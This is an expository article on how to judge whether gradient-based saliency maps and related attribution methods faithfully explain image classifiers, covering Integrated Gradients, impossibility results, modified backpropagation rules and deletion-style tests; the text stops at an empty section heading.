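# Measuring whether gradient-based explanations of neural networks are right

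## What a gradient explanation is and what it claims

An image classifier is a function whose input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and whose output is one score for each class, such as "husky" or "soup bowl". These scores are called logits, and a final step called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. A neural network computes the logits in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero.

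A large network has millions of weights, and reading them doesn't explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a husky. Attribution methods partly explain such a result by giving each input feature a score for how much it matters to one output of the network. For an image, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where an attribution could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction. A doctor who acts on such a map needs it to show correctly what the network relied on, and checking that has turned out to be hard.

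### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

Write S(x) for the logit of one class when the input is x, and xᵢ for a single pixel value. The pure gradient scores that pixel value by the derivative

gᵢ(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the logit changes as xᵢ changes and everything else stays put. A backward pass yields all these derivatives at once. A signal starts at the logit and travels down through the layers. The weights multiply it on the way, and each ReLU lets it through if that unit was active for this image and stops it if not. The whole map costs one forward and one backward run of the network, which is a good part of its appeal.

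Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this method to a large image classifier. They justified it by starting with a linear class score, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel.

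A slope is not yet a contribution, though. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a formula for somebody's capital after ten years, given two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the amounts. Now let the investor put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second. The first accounts for 10,500 of the final capital and the second for 1,000. An investor deciding where the next coin should go wants the gradient. One who wants to know where the money came from has to multiply each slope by its amount, and that product is gradient times input:

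xᵢ · ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In the investment formula, the estimate is exact (up to its sign). In a network, it extends the slope at x in a straight line to zero, but the function may bend in between.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes account of the bends. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any features, often a black image. The method then moves from x′ to x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

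IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Since the path integral adds up every small change in output between the baseline and the input, the scores of all features sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, an average over a finite number of steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. With a black baseline and a single step at the image itself, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

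### Saturation

A network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows why Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path. The output equals x between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU returns 0 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Yet moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1, and x is the only input that could have caused the change. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 attributes the whole change to x. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

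This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) tested thirty random photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training such classifiers. Each photograph was scaled up from black to full brightness while the GoogLeNet network's score for the photograph's top class was recorded. The score flattened for all thirty, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores before the softmax also flattened, so the softmax alone cannot be the cause. A good classifier should behave this way, because dimming a photograph of a camera doesn't change what it shows. But the gradient at full brightness is then taken from the flat part of the curve.

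It is less clear how much follows from saturation. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review the many variants of Integrated Gradients that saturation has inspired. They complain that nobody has established how small gradients relate to noisy maps, or why accumulating gradients along a path should identify the important features.

### Three claims in one picture

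Suppose a saliency map is bright over some patch of a photograph. A reader can take at least three different claims from it:

- Sensitivity: a slight change to these pixels would change the output.
- Removal: taking these pixels away would change the output.
- Recognition: a person would recognise these pixels as evidence for the class.

The pure gradient is exactly right about local sensitivity, because that is what a derivative measures. An experiment could contradict it only by exposing a bug in the code. (At the exact point where a ReLU switches on, there is no derivative and the software has to choose a value, but this is a technicality.) The claims about removal and recognition do need evidence, because the definition of the gradient doesn't guarantee either of them.

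A photograph of a reflex camera shows how much the three can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, computed the gradient for it and found most of the bright pixels to the left of the camera and above it, where a person would see nothing relevant. When they blacked out those areas, the network's score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. The gradient therefore failed on recognition and removal, but it was still correct about sensitivity, because the score responded more to tiny changes in those background pixels than to tiny changes elsewhere in the photograph. They concluded that gradients fail to quantify pixel importance, which is fair if importance means removal. One photograph is little evidence of how often this happens, although they write that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

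Later papers describe gradients more carefully. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) classes plain gradients as "prediction-sensitive" methods, together with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a small regression example, both methods gave a relevance of about one to every feature with a linear effect, regardless of how much the feature contributed to the particular prediction. The paper judges both unsuitable for measuring such contributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also treats saliency as a sensitivity method, and notes that numerical weather prediction uses the same quantity, called adjoint sensitivity, to measure how much a forecast responds to a change in the initial conditions. The gradient is uncontroversial as a measure of sensitivity, but presenting it as the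 reason for a prediction is a problem.

Even when a method satisfies completeness, its scores may not predict what happens when an input is removed, as a small example from Sundararajan and colleagues suggests. Let the function be min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with the input at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and the baseline at zero for both. Since x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from baseline to input, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. These scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. But setting x₂ alone to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, so a reader who used x₂'s score to predict the effect of removing it would be badly wrong.

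Removing pixels also requires choosing what to put in their place. Black is the usual choice, but a photograph with black holes is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. Pixels also rarely affect the prediction on their own. Wang and colleagues note that a dog is still recognisable with one or two pixels missing from its body, and that the prediction may change only when the head or much of the body is removed.

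Nearly every metric in this field can be applied to a pure gradient, or to any other list of scores, but what the result means depends on the claim the metric was built to test. Deletion tests blank out the top-ranked pixels and record how far the network's score falls, so they test claims about the effect of removing pixels. Sanity checks scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, which tests the more basic claim that the map depends on the network at all. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and adds that a map is rarely presented with the question it is meant to answer. For example, fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat".

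### Why there is usually no answer key

Anyone who has a neural network can print out every weight and intermediate value, but there is no agreed way to reduce them to one number per pixel. Wang and colleagues point out that a picture with d features has d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many lists of scores fit. Adding requirements such as completeness narrows the choice without settling it. For min(x₁, x₂), a rival to Integrated Gradients that averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input gives x₁ and x₂ half each. Integrated Gradients gives a different split that also sums to 1, and the Integrated Gradients paper concedes that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed, since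 every method builds in its own assumptions about baselines, paths or perturbations. That may be too sweeping for a specific claim, such as that the network's output score falls when a given patch turns black. This claim can be tested, though the result applies only to that patch and that replacement.

When a map looks wrong, the fault can lie in several places. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labelled "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlighted the eggs, the meat and an area around the chopsticks, while another method highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the eggs and chopsticks or on the shape of the bowl, and Molnar concludes that we do not know. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same problem in 2017. Every empirical test they could think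 of failed to separate faults in the network from faults in the attribution method and artefacts of altering the image, so they based their method on axioms instead.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Judging a map by eye, for lack of an answer key, measures only plausibility. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Labels supplied by people don't measure faithfulness either. They record what the model should have used, but an explanation method has to show what the model did use, whether its prediction was right or wrong.

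Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks words in a text as important. When the model's output is correct, the system marks random content words, and when the output is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users would soon make better decisions with these markings than without them, because the more plausible-looking markings accompany correct outputs, even though the markings would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending next to a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

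They also warn against treating faithfulness as yes or no, since any summary of a model loses something and someone will always find a counterexample. They ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree, and for a way to tell when a method is faithful enough for a given use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to another.

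Early papers on saliency maps mostly offered pictures as evidence. Simonyan and colleagues printed the maps of randomly selected test images, which guards against choosing only the best-looking ones, and left readers to see that the bright areas fell on the objects. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and for photographs they supported this with a row of example images. The product does look sharper, but it contains the photograph as a factor, and Ancona and colleagues remark that nobody knows how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph.

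Simonyan and colleagues measured only whether the maps could locate objects. They took the top 5% of pixels in a map as a sample of the object and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background, used a colour-segmentation program to fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which allowed five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their entry the year before had an error of 50.0%, even though it was trained on hand-drawn boxes and the new network only on class labels. The result was strong for a by-product of a classifier, although it was partly due to the segmentation program.

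As a test of explanation, it falls under the recognition claim. People chose where to put the boxes, and a network may rely on other parts of the image. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the snow and score poorly as a result. More recent work raises the opposite concern, about maps that do highlight the object. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions can follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative for the task. In Atari games, for instance, the informative objects often contrast sharply with a plain background, so a map could highlight them only because of the contrast. The paper calls for re-examining published successes in which the informative features were also visually conspicuous.

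## What can be proved about gradient explanations

Some faults in gradient maps can be proved with algebra, regardless of the images used. The pure gradient of a logit describes exactly how that logit responds to small changes in the input, but readers of saliency maps usually want to know about the classification, which depends on the probabilities that the softmax computes from all the logits.

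### The same classifier with a different gradient

Take a classifier with two classes, husky and wolf, and an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The husky logit is 2x₁ and the wolf logit is 0. A second classifier has the same logits, except that each is larger by 100x₂. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes, so in the second classifier

P(husky) = e^(2x₁ + 100x₂) / (e^(2x₁ + 100x₂) + e^(100x₂)) = e^(2x₁) / (e^(2x₁) + 1)

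gradient of the husky logit = (2, 100), where the first classifier has (2, 0)

The extra term cancels out of the probability, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every possible image, but their saliency maps for "husky" highlight different pixels.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this holds in general. Adding any differentiable function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. The result assumes only that the network ends in a softmax. It also applies to methods built on the logit's gradient. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would give the second pixel an extra score of 100x₂, and the scores would still satisfy completeness because the logit has grown by the same amount.

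Some choices of output score avoid the problem. In the difference between two logits, such as husky minus wolf, g subtracts out. The probability of a class is safe too, and so is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss for class i is

−∇Sᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ

so ∇g enters once with a minus sign and once weighted by probabilities that add up to one, and the two cancel.

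However, when the network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then dominate the map. They also show that nearly equal losses don't guarantee similar gradients. Adding a small, fast ripple ε·sin(mx) changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the slope can change by up to 1,000. This second result is weaker than the first because the loss does change slightly and the rippled function is unusual.

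Neither argument shows that ordinary training produces a misleading g. Srinivas and Fleuret were themselves puzzled that gradients look so orderly when classification constrains them so little. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. If so, the gradient points towards a more typical husky and does not show what separates a husky from a wolf. In 2020 they tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, by training networks whose implicit image model was better or worse than usual. They then replaced the pixels that the gradients ranked lowest with the image's average value and recorded the accuracy. Gradients from the networks with better image models were better at finding pixels that a network could do without. They even did this better for an ordinary network than that network's own gradients did.

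That last result is a problem for anyone who wants a map to describe one particular network, because gradients from a different network worked better. It's unclear why, since a plain penalty on the size of the gradient brought a similar improvement, so smoothness may be the cause as much as a better image model. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers or, failing that, recommend using them only on networks trained in one of these two ways. Practice seems to have changed little. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still defines the logit as the quantity to explain in a classifier.

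### What a complete attribution leaves open

Completeness doesn't prevent the logit problem, and it is one of the two assumptions behind a more general negative result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what an attribution can reveal about how a model would behave if one feature changed by a chosen amount and the others stayed fixed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether raising their credit score would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray, which it should ignore.

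Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: as before, the scores account for the whole change in output from the baseline, which may now also be a set of examples whose outputs are averaged.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that the method would give to its own function alone.

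Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature to every combination of the other features.

For a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the two properties together determine every score. Feature j must get fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. The score therefore depends only on the values of fⱼ at the input and over the baseline, not on the shape of the curve between them.

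For example, models A and B each take a single feature t, with the input at t = 2 and the baseline at t = 0. Between t = 1.5 and t = 2.5, A equals t + 3 and B equals 7 − t, so both give 5 at the input. Outside that range, each model is extended with straight lines so that it gives 0 at the baseline. Every complete method must assign the feature a score of 5 in both models, even though raising t slightly from 2 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

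Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about guessing by treating the user as somebody running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves one way near the input, for instance that its output rises, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees the attribution and nothing else, and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Let a be the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and b the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Then for any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

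a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution already achieves a + b = 1. The proof constructs a pair of models like A and B for any two behaviours the user might want to tell apart. Both models get the same score, so the test cannot distinguish them.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question, as a black image usually does. Second, the set of possible models must include the straight-line extensions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent exactly. The result would not hold for linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

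Since a and b are worst cases, the theorem doesn't establish whether a complete method usually works on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this question mathematically for the simple curves axⁿ − x. With a drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

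They also ran experiments in 2022, training ten small networks on each of eight datasets and moving single features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Pure gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods performed about as well as guessing. The image result needs some caution because each feature was a single pixel, which often has very little effect on the output. For movements much smaller than the ones tested, the output sometimes didn't change at all.

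People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted near-zero Shapley values, which SHAP computes, to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A score of zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect, just as a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

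#### Is the pure gradient exempt?

The theorem does not apply to the pure gradient, because the derivatives don't add up to a difference in output. In the example above, the gradient is +1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is correct in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough range, a test based on the gradient can detect without error whether the output responds to a feature, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

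The exemption no longer applies when the range is larger or when the question is about removing a feature. If model A is changed to output 5 at the baseline as well, but stays the same near the input, its gradient at the input is still +1. Setting the feature to its baseline value now changes nothing, whereas before it lowered the output by 5. The gradient at the input therefore cannot be used to distinguish the original model from the changed one, but a complete attribution can.

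Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, one changes its pixels many times and checks whether the output moves. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, an effect of a given size must extend over a range of inputs, so random trials will eventually find it. They estimate that testing whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs. This would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a watermark much better than a full photograph.

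The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, doesn't answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey describe it, not quite accurately, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that some requirements conflict, because no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order). Two equally accurate models may rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, but a stable ranking has to stay the same. This matters to anyone who retrains a model and expects the same explanation, but it doesn't count against a gradient taken from one fixed network.

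### Backward rules that lose the class

Written out for a plain ReLU network, the backward pass behind the pure gradient is a product with one matrix for each layer:

W₁ᵀM₁ · W₂ᵀM₂ · … · WₙᵀMₙ · v

where the W are the layers' weights, the M switch off the inactive units, and v selects the class to explain. Many methods replace these matrices with others in the hope of a cleaner map. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) all use the z⁺ rule. Each unit hands its relevance down to the units below in proportion to their positive contributions, and the rule ignores negative contributions. Every entry in the resulting matrices is therefore zero or positive.

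*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that multiplying a vector by a long series of such matrices gives almost the same result, up to scale, whatever the starting vector. Suppose a network has two units in each layer, and every unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to the other. An explanation of "husky" starts with all the relevance on the left unit, (1, 0), and an explanation of "wolf" starts with all of it on the right, (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After ten layers, they are (0.5005, 0.4995) and (0.4995, 0.5005), too close to tell apart by eye.

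Two vectors with no negative coordinates are at most a right angle apart. A non-negative matrix turns each of them into a mixture of the matrix's columns, so both land inside the cone that those columns span, and every further matrix narrows the cone. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, so it can be written as a single column c times a single row γᵀ. Applying this product to any starting signal v gives c multiplied by the number γᵀv. The choice of class therefore affects only the strength or sign of the map, and normalising the map for display removes the strength.

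The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. In convolutional layers, where each unit is connected to only a small patch of the layer below, the product of the matrices converges more slowly across the image, and where the patches don't overlap, it converges only within each location. A real network has a finite number of layers, so how far the product has converged has to be measured.

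Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs. They started the backward pass from two random signals and recorded the angle between them at each layer. For most of the modified rules, the signals became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These rules also produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class. For one photograph, the z⁺ rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because test images usually contain only one kind of object, and because it is easy to blame the network for an odd map.

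The guarantee does not hold when the matrix has negative entries. For example, a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1) keeps the two signals at right angles however often it is applied. The pure gradient uses the weights with their signs, so the theorem does not apply to it. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, did not converge in the tests either. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the method converged as their theory predicted, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

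Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so it is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel indicating that it tends to reconstruct the input image. Some later fixes to the z⁺ rule subtract the map for all other classes or use signed rules in the last few layers. Both make the map depend more on the class, but neither prevents the convergence in the layers below.

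*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps display the input information that the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for the input. It also criticizes earlier theories for explaining known failures without predicting new behaviour. That seems a little unfair to Sixt and colleagues, whose altered DeepLIFT behaved as predicted. Even on the new reading, a fully converged map could not show which information counted towards "husky" and which towards "wolf".

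### Methods that turn out to be the same

Not every modified rule departs from the gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved in 2017 that several methods differ only in the factor that the backward pass applies at each non-linear unit. Here f is the non-linear function, z is the unit's input, and z̄ is the unit's input when the network runs on the baseline. The last column shows the result of applying each formula to the saturating function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 with baseline 0.

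| Method | Factor at each unit | Final multiplication | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x | 0 |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | x | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − baseline | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the path | x − baseline | 1 |

ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z where gradient times input uses the derivative of f, plus a small number ε to prevent division by zero. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two methods are the same in a network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs. They differ for a sigmoid, whose value at zero is ½. At z = 0.001 the ratio is about 500, whereas the derivative is about ¼, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then gave meaningless maps.

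If the network also has no bias terms (constants added to its weighted sums) and the baseline is black, all four methods give the same result. Every unit is then zero for the black image, so the DeepLIFT factor reduces to f(z)/z. Brightening the image from black multiplies every unit by the same factor without switching any ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path and averaging doesn't change it. This result doesn't apply to the saturating function, which cannot flatten without bias terms.

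These results affect how much weight to give to agreement between methods. Gradient times input and ε-LRP compute the same thing on a ReLU network, so matching maps from the two are no evidence that either is right.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are similar but not always identical, because averaging the slope at each unit is not the same as averaging the slope of the whole network. In their 2017 experiments, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was a good approximation of Integrated Gradients most of the time, especially for simple networks, but that it failed in recurrent networks that multiply signals together. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) rises from 0 to 4 when the inputs change from a baseline of zero to x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2. The formula in the table gives each input a score of 4, so the scores sum to 8 and DeepLIFT violates completeness, which it was designed to satisfy.

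The crudest removal test, which sets one feature to zero and records the drop in output, also fits into this scheme. The drop equals the feature's value times its average gradient as that feature alone goes from zero to its actual value. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient as all the features move together. The two methods can therefore disagree when features interact, as they did for min(x₁, x₂).

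*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends this work to fourteen methods. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) review the theory as a whole. They sort the methods into seven families, each with its own formula, but still regard it as unresolved which method, if any, faithfully reflects what the inputs contribute. They consider proofs more promising than experiments, because experimental tests often give conflicting results and none is generally accepted.

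Proofs alone may not be enough to show that an explanation is right. Deng and colleagues count the Shapley value as a success for theory because it is the only attribution that satisfies a certain set of axioms. But SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, is one of the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues found to be close to guessing. Both results can be true, because axioms that determine how to divide the credit need not make the division useful for predicting anything. Deng and colleagues also infer from the disagreement between methods that some must be unfaithful, on the stated assumption that only one attribution is faithful. That assumption seems doubtful, because a gradient and a complete attribution measure different things.

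### What remains for experiment

The proofs leave little to test about sensitivity except the choice of score, but experiments can still measure how large the shared function g is in networks that people train.

Whether the scores predict the effect of removing a feature is much more open. In the additive models that Bilodeau and colleagues use for their proof, a complete and linear score with a single baseline equals the effect of setting the feature to that baseline, so the theorem doesn't rule out that use. In real networks, which are not additive, the size of the error depends on how strongly the pixels interact. The pure gradient has no guarantee about removal in either kind of model. None of these theorems applies to recognition, which is a claim about people.

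Because of rank-one convergence, the map may not depend on the later layers at all, which is a more basic problem than any of these. Sixt and colleagues' theorem shows which rules are at risk, but not how much a given network's map still depends on its later layers. That has to be measured, for instance by randomising the later weights and seeing how much the map changes.

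## Tests that remove parts of the input

Readers may take a bright patch on a saliency map to mean that the network needed those pixels. They can check this by removing the pixels and running the network again. Most metrics for saliency maps are versions of this experiment. They differ in how many pixels they remove at once, what they replace them with, and whether they use the saliency scores themselves or only their order.

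A function of three inputs is small enough to try every possible removal:

f(x) = x₁·x₂ + x₃, at x = (2, 1, 1)

The output is 3 and the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 1) = (1, 2, 1). Removing an input here means setting it to zero. The last column below is the sum of gradient times input over the removed inputs.

| Inputs removed | Output afterwards | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
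| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The gradient-based estimate is right except when x₁ and x₂ are removed together. Removing either one eliminates their joint contribution, x₁·x₂ = 2, but the estimate includes that loss twice when both are removed.

### Removing the highest scores first

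Pixel flipping began as a test for black-and-white images. It flips the pixels one by one, starting with the highest score, and tracks the classifier's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They ranked small square regions by their scores, replaced the top region with random colours, recorded the class score, and carried on down the ranking. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, their summary score is

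AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

averaged over all test images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger value means that the output fell sooner.

In the example, the gradient ranks x₂ first and ties x₁ with x₃. If x₁ is removed second, the drops are 0, 2, 2 and 3, and the AOPC is 1.75. If x₃ is removed second, the drops are 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the AOPC is 2. The second order scores higher because x₁ no longer contributes once x₂ is zero. A ranking computed at the original input cannot reflect this.

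Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced the first 100 regions of each image, each 9 by 9 pixels and together about 16% of the picture, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to average out the randomness. They compared pure gradients with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and with deconvolution, an older method that uses a changed backward rule. Relevance Propagation scored highest on all three collections and the gradient lowest. On one collection, SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order.

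Gradients did better with the same classifier on MIT Places, the collection it was trained on, at least for the first regions removed. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs were too unlike the training data for the gradients to be informative. They also note that a gradient describes a change in one direction, whereas their test replaces a region with arbitrary colours. The poor result is therefore evidence only against using the gradient to predict the effect of removing a region.

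One version of Relevance Propagation in this test, ε-LRP, is the same as gradient times input on a ReLU network when ε is small. Part of its advantage over the gradient maps may therefore come from multiplying by the image and from keeping plus and minus signs, which the gradient maps discarded.

#### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets pixels to zero, from most to least important, until the image is empty. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order until the image is complete, so a larger area is better.

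The deletion and insertion tests use different fillings. Adding pixels to a plain canvas can create misleading shapes. For instance, the network may classify an oval patch on grey as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blurring for insertion because it avoids sharp edges. But blurring works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can recognise a small blurred region from its surroundings. Their comparison on ImageNet did not include the pure gradient.

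Deletion and insertion can disagree about the same ranking, as the example shows. Breaking the gradient's tie in favour of x₁ gives the order x₂, x₁, x₃, and breaking it the other way gives x₂, x₃, x₁. With zeros as the starting point for insertion and straight lines between the steps:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
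|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1.17 | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1.17 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.83 |

The second order does better on the deletion test and worse on the insertion test, because removing one factor is enough to eliminate a product, but restoring the product requires both factors.

Something similar happens with photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion starts near the real image, while insertion starts near an arbitrary baseline that may be far from it. Sharp maps tend to do well at deletion, and spread-out maps at insertion because they add more secondary information early. The paper favors deletion for this reason. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also favors deletion, and adds that both scores depend largely on the first few steps. In its insertion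 test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, gradient times input scored no higher than a random control map in three of four comparisons, including one where it scored 0.194 against the random map's 0.233.

Published areas are also hard to compare across papers. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), researchers usually score every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%. A method that finds a few decisive pixels will look better if the test stops early.

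### Comparing the scores with the drops

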